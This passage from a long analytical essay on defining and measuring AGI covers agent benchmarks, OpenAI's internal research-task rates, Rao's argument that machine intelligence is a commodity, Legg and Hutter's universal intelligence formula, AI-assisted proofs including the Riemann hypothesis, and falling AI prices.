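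Astra's 72.6% also includes partial credit, so it doesn't mean that Astra can finish 72.6% of the tasks, and it covers only a subset that works offline. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. If they all counted equally, a model that passed 20 of them would score 74% on an expense claim even if it never submitted the claim. The score does show real progress, and OpenAI estimates that Astra needs about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks are less professional than they may sound, since a small group of trained annotators wrote about 90% of them, partly after watching tutorials on software they didn't know.

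Practitioners had a larger role in the benchmark in *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026). More than 250 experts helped develop it and contributed projects they had already finished, which had often taken days or weeks. The tasks cover 55 fields but exclude industries whose main work isn't digital. Software grades most of the tasks strictly. For example, a model that writes instructions for a cutting machine can score zero if they would make the tool collide with something, however good the rest is. In June the best combination of model and harness fully passed 24% of the public tasks. No combination passed more than one of the 38 hardest tasks.

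OpenAI reported 59.3% for Astra in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher in November. The November comparison gives partial credit, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), so these figures are not comparable with the 24%. OpenAI also reported that the new model scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2, but Fable's score covers 113 tasks and Astra's covers 122, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model had replaced Fable.

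The exam can include only tasks that software can mark, so Sun and colleagues reject "design an RPG game with monsters" but accept a task to reproduce an existing game. In most creative jobs, the client pays for the design, and there is no existing work to copy.

To do well on AutomationBench, a model has to automate a workflow with several steps, and being able to explain the workflow isn't enough. Astra scored 41.4%, more than double GPT-5.6 Sol's 18.1%, but OpenAI gave no human score for comparison.

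Even a perfect score on any of these four benchmarks couldn't establish that a system meets the charter's definition. The benchmarks test samples of computer work and don't weight the results by wages, so they can't show that a system is better at "most" work under any of the three ways of counting.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI has also measured how well its agents do work that its own researchers need. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents working without help succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. The estimated rate for the longer tasks had been 13% in March. Results varied greatly by kind of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

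These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that part of the improvement may come from changes in what people delegate. People also kept much of the most valuable work for themselves. The researchers who handled GPT-6 Astra's initial training credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they described developing some ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

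TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) says work that seems complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

Requiring a higher success rate shortens the tasks agents can handle. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents at OpenAI reach an 80% success rate only on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes, and agents at Google only on tasks of about nine minutes. Estimates based on public benchmarks put the figure at nearly nine hours, about 33 times as long as OpenAI's. The 16 minutes already includes an adjustment in the agents' favour for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. The size of that adjustment is a matter of judgment, but a somewhat different one wouldn't close so large a gap. Real tasks often lack the clear instructions and definite end that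 benchmark tasks have.

Agents can be extremely useful without being reliable. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. An agent that fails more than half of its three-hour assignments can still be worth that much because it works faster than a person and can do several things at once. A system can therefore be very valuable to an employer well before it outperforms the employees.

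### The ten Marcus–Brundage tasks

Marcus and Brundage drew up their list at the end of 2024 for a bet on what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. Like the benchmarks, most of it consists of things that a person might be paid to produce. The ten tasks fall into three groups:

- Understanding something new: follow an unfamiliar film, including its jokes and plot twists; answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text; and learn a new video game within hours.
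- Skilled work: write short biographies without made-up facts; write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description; and translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.
- Exceptional work with little or no human help: write a Pulitzer-calibre book, write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, and make a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery.

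A system has to do eight of the tasks to pass, and the first two groups contain only seven. Even if it did all seven perfectly, it would still have to write a great book or screenplay, or make a great discovery. Very few people could pass. Almost no one could do even the first seven, since lawyers don't usually write large programs or formalise proofs. If the list is a definition of human-level ability, Forrester is therefore right to complain that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence, because Marcus and Brundage's list describes something closer to a talented workforce than to a person.

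But they treat eight successes as strong evidence of generality, not as a requirement for it. A system that passed would be very hard to dismiss as narrow. If a system managed only seven, we could conclude little, because nearly every human would do worse.

### Whether usefulness is part of intelligence

A more basic objection to defining AGI by economic value is that earning money is an effect of intelligence, not part of it. A mathematician who proves a deep theorem and puts it in a drawer has shown as much intelligence as one who wins a prize for the same proof. Profits can also change while a system stays the same. If a regulator banned machine-drafted reports, the system in the engineering firm would lose most of its economic value but would still write reports just as well.

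This objection seems decisive against the $100 billion test. It is weaker against the charter, which defines AGI by how well a system does the work, not by what it earns. But the charter still relies on the market to determine which abilities matter. For example, people are often paid to care for someone else's parent but not their own, although both require much the same understanding.

Reliability is partly a matter of intelligence, though some people would say that it too makes intelligence useful without being part of it. If a model fails because a server crashes, its intelligence isn't in question. But when the models in OSWorld 2.0 lost track of a constraint they had encountered an hour earlier, or didn't detect that their answer was wrong, they lacked memory and self-monitoring, which most psychologists would count as part of intelligence.

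The best reply to the objection is that forecasters and governments need to know about AI's effects. A labour ministry wants to know which jobs machines will be able to do, how soon and at what cost. It would learn very little about that from Chen and his co-authors' argument that models are already generally intelligent. Sun and colleagues similarly call economic output "the metric that ultimately matters".

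A definition based on economic value is useful for planning around employment but much less useful for anticipating danger. Without its production safeguards, Astra could find unknown vulnerabilities and use them to break into well-defended browsers, and OpenAI places Astra in its "Critical" category for cybersecurity. Few people do this work for a living, so this ability would barely register in a count of jobs or wages, but a government would be foolish to ignore it.

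### Intelligence as a quantity of labour

If AGI means doing people's work, a natural way to measure intelligence is in the units employers use for labour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation already does this, logging 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every eight hours of human labour. Because a workday has a price, employers can compare the cost of machine work with salaries. OpenAI made that kind of comparison for GPT-5.2, which it said produced its GDPval work at less than 1% of what the experts cost.

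Brockman prefers to measure "price per task", because a cheap model that needs dozens of attempts may cost more than an expensive one that succeeds immediately. This is much better than comparing token prices, provided that the price includes the cost of people's time. Suppose an engineer earns $100 an hour and a task takes three hours, so it costs $300 by hand. An agent attempts it for $60, and the engineer spends half an hour, or $50, checking the result. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time and the engineer redoes the failed tasks, the average cost is $60 + $50 + 0.54 × $300, or $272. The firm saves only about 9%, even though the agent's attempt costs 80% less than the engineer's work. With a 79% success rate, the average cost would fall to $173.

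Counting workdays hides this difference, since a day an agent spends successfully monitoring a training run counts the same as a day it spends writing code that someone has to throw away. It also treats all labour as a single commodity, which is accurate enough for many tasks. But if nobody on a team can think of the right experiment, a thousand extra agent-workdays of running the wrong ones won't make up for it.

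## General knowledge for sale or universal ability: the commodity argument against AGI

An employer who counts agent-workdays treats machine labour as a uniform good. In *Commodity Intelligence*, an essay of May 2026, the writer Venkatesh Rao goes further and argues that the intelligence itself is generic, because models get it from knowledge that is already common property. He calls the models "truly amazing" but objects to the name "general intelligence", which he thinks confuses two meanings of "general".

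### Rao's argument

His argument has five premises:

1. Language models draw mostly on settled knowledge that many people already share.
2. They get worse outside their training data, as that data ages, and when developers train them on their own output without adding anything new.
3. Every intelligence we know of, natural or artificial, suits the particular circumstances that shaped it.
4. "General" can mean generally available, like the general knowledge in a pub quiz, or it can mean universal, like the knowledge of a god.
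5. Models are generally available, but they are not universal.

Rao concludes that people who call these models artificial general intelligence have mistaken availability for universality.

Rao uses "settled knowledge" to mean ideas that no longer disturb people. A new idea first unsettles the few people who discover it. A larger group then gets used to it, and eventually everyone in the field takes it for granted. He thinks a model trained on ideas from that last stage is robust, while one trained on raw new ideas would be fragile. Settled knowledge can still be hard to use. Classical mechanics is settled, though only a small fraction of people can make full use of it, just as gold is a commodity though most people own little or none.

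Rao came to this view because he was embarrassed by a bot he had built from his older writing. Its software looked up relevant passages and gave them to Claude Sonnet as material for an answer. The bot was meant to sound like him, but it kept drawing on Claude's much wider knowledge and talked at length about subjects he knows nothing about and doesn't care about. To make it interesting again, he added filters modelled on his own ignorance, indifference and blind spots.

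Rao argues that a general intelligence in the strong sense could only have improved the bot, by making it a fuller version of himself. That doesn't follow, because someone who knew everything would also bore his readers if nobody had told them to hold back. Playing a particular person well means leaving out what that person doesn't know, and Claude apparently managed this once Rao had added the filters. The episode is good evidence that wide knowledge doesn't come with a personality, but it has little to do with how general the model is.

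Rao's *LLMs as Index Funds*, from April 2025, compares language models to index funds, which hold shares in a whole market and earn roughly the average return. It argues that models track the centre of written language in the same way, which makes them fluent and dependable but unable to break new ground. A year later Rao thought this comparison too generous, because the companies in an index fund still differ from each other. He now compares models to a commodity fund that holds coal, gold and potatoes. Models include crank theories, much as markets include penny stocks, but they mostly reflect what everybody agrees on.

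The comparison between a model and a fund fails when the model combines knowledge from different fields. A fund's return is the weighted average of the returns on its holdings, so it can never exceed the best of them. A model can put a fact from chemistry together with a rule from patent law and reach a conclusion that no chemist or lawyer had written down. Products made from the same commodities can differ, so Premise 1, which is about the inputs, can't settle what a model is able to make from them.

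Rao asserts premise 2 without citing studies, and he says that the same weaknesses appear in people. For example, a doctor who stopped reading journals in 2010 will give outdated advice. If these weaknesses are compatible with general intelligence in people, they can't rule it out in models.

Self-training can improve a model rather than degrade it wherever something reliable checks the model's work. Rao's September 2026 essay, *The Curiously Playable Universe*, describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned by trying to prove or disprove millions of statements in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. AlphaProof generated the attempts itself, but every result from the checker was new information. This is consistent with Rao's position, since he expects decline only when no new information enters.

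### Universal intelligence as a formula

Premise 4 offers universality as the only alternative to availability, so it helps to know what a universal standard would look like. The best-known formal version comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They looked for what psychologists' definitions have in common and settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment can be a game, a puzzle, a job or anything else that responds to what the agent does. They turned this into a formula:

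Υ(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ* ∈ *E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup>

- *π* is the agent, which chooses each action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- *μ* is one environment. It answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup> is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
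- *K*(*μ*) is the complexity of the environment, or the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means that we add up the weighted rewards over every environment in *E*, and the total, Υ(*π*), is the agent's universal intelligence.

In one example, someone tosses two coins repeatedly, and the agent wins whenever it correctly guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one, which wins half the time. If they are heavily biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

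For example, suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A expects a reward of 0.8 in the simpler environment and 0.2 in the more complex one, so it scores 0.8/8 + 0.2/32, or about 0.106. Agent B expects 0.4 and 1.0, so it scores about 0.081. B has the higher unweighted average, 0.7 against 0.5, but A is more intelligent by this measure.

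Legg and Hutter could not count all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They favour simple ones because they think intelligent agents prefer simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Given the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say the next number is 10. But the formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, and its fifth is 58. We reject 58 because the rule behind it is needlessly complicated.

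*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but not the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. Legg and Hutter argue that this effect is small for any reasonable language, though a 20-bit difference in measured complexity could change a weight by a factor of about a million. Their measure, like Chollet's, can't be calculated exactly, which is why *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) says that building a practical test from the definition isn't straightforward.

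The formula's lack of a pass mark matters most for Rao's argument. The range of environments is universal, but an agent's score is a matter of degree, so an agent can fail in countless environments and still outscore another. Even Legg and Hutter's definition, which is about as universal as a definition could be, doesn't require the "divine omniscience" that Rao accuses believers in AGI of expecting.

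### Why no learner is best everywhere

Some people doubt that any system can have universal ability because of the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and others developed in the 1990s. Roughly, if every possible problem counts equally, all learning methods do equally well on average in cases they haven't seen.

Suppose a lamp is either on or off each evening, and a learner watches it for three evenings before predicting the fourth. One learner, Same, predicts that the lamp will stay as it was on the third evening. Another, Switch, predicts the opposite. There are 16 possible sequences of four evenings. Two of them begin on, on, on. Same is right in the one that ends with the lamp on, and Switch is right in the one that ends with it off. Each learner is likewise right once for each of the eight possible beginnings, so each is right in 8 of the 16 sequences. No other rule can do better,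 because every beginning is followed by "on" in one sequence and "off" in another.

If the lamp is in a house where, nine times out of ten, it does the same as the night before, Same is right 90% of the time and Switch is right 10% of the time. They no longer tie because the sequences are no longer equally likely.

Counting all sequences equally gives almost all the weight to worlds with little order. Over 20 evenings, the lamp has 1,048,576 possible sequences, and only 382 of them have two or fewer changes. Real lamps, seasons and sentences are far more regular than most of these sequences. A learner that expects regularity does badly in many imaginable worlds that are unlike ours.

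So premise 3 is true. A learner succeeds because its assumptions fit its surroundings, but those surroundings can be very broad and may include everything that follows the same physical laws. Rao's September essay argues that the world is surprisingly learnable. He points out that rough, simplified descriptions keep preserving what matters in physics, farming and commerce as well as in games. In such a world, a system can suit its circumstances and still be very general.

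### LeCun and Hassabis on whether general intelligence exists

In December 2025 Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly about whether general intelligence exists. LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that it doesn't. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence.

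Hassabis accepted the practical lesson of the no-free-lunch theorem, that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. He described brains and today's large models as approximations of a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation that any other computer can. But he argued that a system with that kind of architecture could, in principle, learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

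This sets the bar for generality much too low. With unlimited time, a program that tried every possible answer would often succeed too, and Legg and Hutter had already pointed out that such success might not take much intelligence. What a system can learn in a reasonable time is more relevant, and here Hassabis had a better argument. People may be poor at chess by a computer's standards, but they invented it, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. LeCun's example shows that people are far from perfect at one game, but it doesn't show that they are narrow.

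Neither man was claiming that the models of the day were AGI. A month later, at Davos, Hassabis said they were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026). LeCun, with Goldfeder and others, has since suggested a different goal. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence* describes their argument that a definition limited to human abilities can't be general.

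Like Rao, they want "general" to cover more than people can do. In ordinary English, the word has a looser meaning. A general store sells groceries, nails and stamps, and we still call it general even though it doesn't sell aircraft engines.

### How alike the models are

If models are like funds that hold the same commodities, those from different companies should give much the same answers. Agreement on right answers is weak evidence for this, since two good calculators also agree. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence. Suppose two models both get a set of four-option questions wrong, and the three wrong options for each question are equally tempting. They would choose the same wrong option about a third of the time by chance. If they did so two-thirds of the time, they would probably have picked up the same misconceptions.

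The six models that Loru and colleagues tested on news sites came from several companies, but all were biased against reliable right-leaning outlets. If the cause was a pattern in the training text, as the researchers suggested, this shared bias is what we would expect from Rao's account. The general factor that Krakauer found across models is less relevant, because two models can get the same score by answering different questions correctly.

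But even if every company's model could do the same wide range of work, each model would still be broad, just as identical twins who both speak six languages are both multilingual. Sameness supports Rao's use of the word "commodity" but not his objection to the word "general".

### Mathematical proofs as a test of originality

Original mathematics is the hardest case for premise 1. Three days before Rao's May essay, OpenAI announced that a model had resolved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. Rao answered that the problem was strange when Erdős first thought of it, but that mathematicians had since spent 80 years making it familiar. In his view, they had fully absorbed the groundwork, even though nobody had solved the problem.

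Many of the later results fit this description. Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, puts AI's successes into two categories, neither of which requires a new concept: counterexamples to statements people had been trying to prove, and new applications of known techniques. His main example of the first is the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which was hard to find among a huge number of possibilities but quick to check.

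The November proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture fits the commodity argument less well. In 2008 the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed that quantum computers can't be exponentially faster than ordinary ones on problems without special structure, if we measure speed by how often a computer has to read its data. They turned this into a claim about low-degree polynomials with yes-or-no inputs. If the value of such a polynomial varies enough, at least one input must influence it considerably. For example, the average of a million coin flips is such a polynomial. No single flip influences it much, which is consistent with the claim because the average hardly varies.

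The startup Physical Superintelligence gave the problem to its research system, which runs on a non-public Anthropic model, and the system found a full proof on the third day. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026), the proof builds on work by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer, but its key step is a new inequality derived by pairing up the binary inputs in a special way. The groundwork was settled, as Rao would expect, but the inequality was not part of it.

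The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, is a better test because experts had already said what they thought a proof would need. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes a March 2026 interview in which Terence Tao said mathematicians were "pretty sure" it would take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, cites a later forecast in which Tao thought the problem needed something beyond current AI and might be solved in 2050. The proof came 35 days later. Mowshowitz adds that with earlier results, one could suspect that AI had only solved famous problems that happened to suit it. That is harder to believe about the Riemann hypothesis, because it was the problem people had most often named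 in advance.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November. He and Claude had written it in about 17 million lines of Lean, and independent experts confirmed it the next day. Alpöge describes it as a descendant of Stepanov's proof of a similar hypothesis about function fields, where functions take the place of numbers. Stepanov's argument relies on multiplicity, which is roughly the number of times a function equals zero at the same point. Mathematicians detect this by differentiating the function, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

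Alpöge found a simpler problem to imitate, which led him and Claude to theta lifts, a technique for turning one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. They linked theta lifts in a chain, with each link standing in for some of the missing multiplicity. Claude suggested making the number of links the square root of the length of the sum over primes they wanted to control, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand links. Alpöge thought this suggestion would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

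Specialists already knew many of the proof's tools. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Naskręcki, 2026) lists theta lifts, Galois representations and bounds of a kind associated with Iwasawa theory, all established parts of number theory. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) catalogs the published results that the Lean proof uses. This supports Rao's claim about groundwork.

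But some of the groundwork was only weeks old. Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results. In one of them he recognised Stepanov's argument without the multiplicity. Mathematicians had not had 80 years to absorb that result, which came from another company's AI. Still, a person made the connection, and Alpöge says he set the direction before Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

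Mathematicians don't yet know whether the proof contains new concepts. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, used many things people had already toyed with. At first glance, he thought Claude's proof had "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard said it was too early to tell how much was deep new theory and how much existing technique. Tao had also allowed for a new connection between areas, and using long chains of theta lifts to control sums over primes seems to be at least such a connection.

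Shorter versions of the proof may help mathematicians see whether a simple new idea lies behind its 17 million lines. Within five days, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had worked with Claude to cut it to about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of its original length. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but leaves one arithmetic bound underived.

### What could count against Rao

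Rao gives a fuller version of his reply in his September essay, published before the Riemann proof. He argues that mathematicians spent more than a century turning their subject into "game boards", with exact definitions, permitted moves and, in Lean, an automatic referee, and that AI then played very well on boards people had built.

This is persuasive as history, but less so as a reason to think that models lack general ability, because people also rely on what others have already worked out. A human number theorist, for example, learns theta lifts from earlier work, and nobody calls the resulting theorem a commodity.

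The reply is also too easy to make, because any problem that someone can state precisely already has definitions and techniques around it. Rao could say after each new proof that the groundwork was digested. If he would say that about every possible proof, then no proof is evidence for or against his view.

Rao does much better when he describes a harder achievement. In his example, one AI proves a million correct theorems that nobody finds interesting. Another AI notices that 800,000 of them are instances of a single structure that nobody has named. It defines the structure and proves three general theorems that make most of the million proofs unnecessary. Rao thinks the second AI has done more mathematics, and he accepts that machines may one day do such work. If one did, that would count against premise 1, because the structure would not have been common knowledge beforehand.

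One test of a model's originality is whether mathematicians adopt a concept it introduced and use it on problems the concept wasn't designed for, but that could take years. A quicker test is to leave a known concept out of the training data and see whether the model comes up with something similar. Rao points out that people reasoned well about dice for centuries before Andrei Kolmogorov gave probability its modern foundations in 1933, so developers could train a model only on texts from before then. Success would be strong evidence of originality, but failure would mean less, because hardly anyone could have done what Kolmogorov did and the model would have far less text to learn from.

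### The meaning of "general" that Rao leaves out

Even if Rao were right about every proof, his conclusion wouldn't follow, because premise 4 omits what defenders of present-day AGI usually mean by the term. Chen and his co-authors, for example, mean human-like breadth. A system could have that breadth without being generally available, if it were locked inside one laboratory, and while being far from universal, if it failed in most of Legg and Hutter's environments.

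Rao accuses his opponents of a motte-and-bailey, which means defending a modest claim when challenged and then returning to an ambitious one. This is true of some of them, who argue from breadth that AGI has arrived and then talk as though such a system could solve any problem. The mistake is easy to make about a company whose valuation depends on the ambitious claim. But the accusation doesn't apply to Chen and his co-authors, who make only the modest claim.

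Rao's argument works better as a prediction about depth. He expects machines to do best where knowledge is settled and answers can be checked, and to have more trouble with child-rearing, diplomacy and starting companies, where the goal changes or other people react to what you do. The proofs of 2026 are consistent with this, since Lean could check them. Understanding AI similarly raises the possibility that models can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Such a model could be broad and still be much better at some tasks than others.

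He is also right that a model's default answer is available to anyone who asks, so people who want something distinctive may have to contribute it themselves. His September essay, which he wrote with AI, is a small example. He had the thesis before he started, but at first he kept it from the model to see whether it would emerge from questions about mathematics, programming and physics. In the end he stated it himself, and the model could then do much of the outlining and drafting.

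## Whether machine intelligence is traded as a commodity

Rao's argument is about the knowledge models contain. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have made bolder claims, about how cheap and plentiful machine intelligence will be, and we can compare some of these with actual prices.

### "Too cheap to meter"

Altman (2025) wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay of 10 June, that "Intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp". He expected the cost of intelligence to fall to near the cost of electricity as machines took over building data centres. He said an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a thousand queries would cost about 5 cents.

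The phrase "too cheap to meter" dates from 1954, when Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that the next generation would have electricity that cheap at home. The prediction failed, partly because nuclear plants cost so much to build, even though their fuel is cheap. Similarly, one more answer from an AI system costs very little, but somebody has to pay for the chips, buildings and training first.

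At a BlackRock infrastructure conference in early 2026, Sam Altman called "too cheap to meter" an old energy-industry phrase that "didn't quite work", according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*. He also said that intelligence would be a utility, like electricity or water, and that "people buy it from us on a meter". The two ideas don't fit together well, since nobody would meter something too cheap to meter. A utility also doesn't necessarily face competition. Most households can't change their water company, and "from us" suggests that Altman hopes for customers who can't switch either.

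In "Machines of Loving Grace", an October 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that a company could reuse the computers that trained a model to run millions of copies of it, each working roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", now his best-known phrase. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains that the phrase refers to machines with Nobel-level ability in many fields. He used it again in "The Adolescence of Technology" (26 January 2026), where he warned that such a country might be the most serious national security threat in a century, as Fortune (2026) reported.

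*The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI* (Kirgis, 2026) joins the two slogans into one fantasy, in which the geniuses produce the intelligence that is too cheap to meter. Neither claim implies the other, since the geniuses' work could be very expensive and a very cheap model might not be genius-level.

### Tokens and tasks

A commodity needs a standard unit, suppliers whose units are interchangeable, and competition on price. A kilowatt-hour of electricity boils the same amount of water whoever generated it. AI companies bill by the token, which measures the amount of text but not its quality, so a token from one model may be worth more than a token from another.

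Models also differ in how many tokens they need, so a change in token price is a poor guide to the change in what a task costs. When OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra as its leading model, the price rose from $4 to $10 per million input tokens and from $20 to $50 per million output tokens. Both new prices are 2.5 times the old ones, a rise of 150%, although Live Science reports it as 250%. On a set of general tests, Astra used about 10% fewer output tokens than Sol and cost about 75% more per task. On software engineering tests, it used about a third as many tokens in total, which would make a task about 17% cheaper (2.5 × ⅓ ≈ 0.83) if the mix of input and output tokens stayed the same.

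Customers also pay for tokens they never see. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents* (Bien), a developer describes giving Amazon's new model Ergo and Claude Opus 5.5 the same job, turning a podcast transcript into a summary with links. One step of the Ergo run used 4,749 output tokens, of which about 300 were visible and the rest were reasoning.

The cost of a completed task is a better measure, for the reasons Brockman gave when he preferred "price per task". *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) calculates this by dividing the cost of one attempt by the chance that it succeeds, then compares the result with the cost of a human expert. If an attempt costs $2 and works half the time, a correct answer costs $4 on average. This still doesn't give the market a single unit like the kilowatt-hour, because fixing a program and checking a lease are different products. At best, each kind of task could have its own market.

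### The price of a fixed level of ability

The best evidence that intelligence is becoming a commodity is a study by the research organisation Epoch AI of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman and Bye (2026) summarise it in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. For each date in the last three years, Epoch AI's researchers looked for the cheapest model that could reach a given score. They considered both the number of tokens each model used and its price per token (Pplware, *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*).

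The price of reaching a given score fell by an average of 47% per quarter, or about 13-fold per year. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 reached a certain score on a PhD-level science exam for about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question. At the average rate, the price of a given score halves in a little over three months. The price of household electricity in the United States took about 14 years to halve between 1892 and 1973.

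These figures assume a customer who always switches to the cheapest model, which few customers do, and developers may have trained some models specifically for the tests. Nils Lehr, commenting on the summary, asked how much of the fall in prices comes from investors letting AI companies sell at a loss. Probably little of it does, because a steady subsidy lowers prices but doesn't make them keep falling 13-fold every year.

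Token prices have fallen more slowly than the price of a given ability. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that they fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, with the price of economy models halving every 1.1 years and that of mid-range models every 1.55 years. The two results are compatible because a new economy model can often do what only an expensive model could do a year earlier, so the ability gets much cheaper even if the price of economy tokens hardly changes.

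A falling price doesn't prove competition, as the patented drug example showed, and both o3 and Luna came from OpenAI. But there are other signs of competition. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their token prices within six weeks, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. They also compete with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

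### Where open models can replace closed ones

Ergo is one of these. Amazon (2026) released it on 1 December and published a comparison with its rivals, based mostly on Amazon's own test runs. Five of the tests show how much the answer depends on the kind of work (all scores are out of 100):

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Ergo (open) | GPT-6 Astra (closed) | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) |
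|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA 1.0 (professional work) | 89.0 | 86.2 | 87.5 | 90.8 | 84.4 |
| DeepSWE (software) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 71.2 | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| AI SWE (software tasks from Amazon) | 58.6 | 65.4 | 80.8 | 85.3 | 78.7 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 35.7 | 21.3 | 67.9 | 61.2 | 70.2 |
| Ultra Long Horizon | 13.1 | 20.5 | 44.9 | 60.1 | 72.6 |

The five models score so closely on the first two tests that a buyer could choose among them by price. The tests may just have become too easy to separate the models, but that doesn't matter to a customer whose work is equally easy. On the last test, however, Fable passes more than three times as many tasks as Ergo.

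AI SWE, Amazon's set of software tasks, helps estimate how far behind open models are, because Amazon kept the tasks out of Ergo's training. Ergo, an open model, beat Opus 4.8, which scored 40.8. Opus 4.8 had led OSWorld 2.0, a test of office work, in June, so an open model had overtaken a recent leader on Amazon's software tasks within about six months. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models small enough to run on a home graphics card were a year or less behind.

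Open weights also bring the market closer to having interchangeable suppliers, since any company with suitable hardware can run the same model and compete on price. Ergo doesn't quite achieve this because the competitors best able to undercut Amazon need its permission to sell access to the model. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that a company selling access needs a separate agreement with Amazon if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any 12 months.

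When two models can do the same job, customers may still care how they do it. In Bien's comparison, Ergo and Opus chose the same title for the podcast and identified the same five people. Opus asked whether to leave a personal topic about the guest out of the summary, while Ergo included it without asking. The Opus run cost $1.04 and the Ergo run between $0.21 and $0.35, but Bien thought Opus was worth the extra money for this job.

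### The cost of a passed task

Amazon's AI SWE test shows what a cheap model saves. Ergo cost an average of $1.41 per task. Expansión's *Amazon desafía a las IA chinas con un modelo abierto* (2026) reports that Opus cost about ten times as much in the same test, or roughly $14.10:

| | Ergo | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 100 tasks | $141 | $1,410 |
| Tasks passed | 65.4 | 85.3 |
| Cost per passed task | $2.16 | $16.53 |

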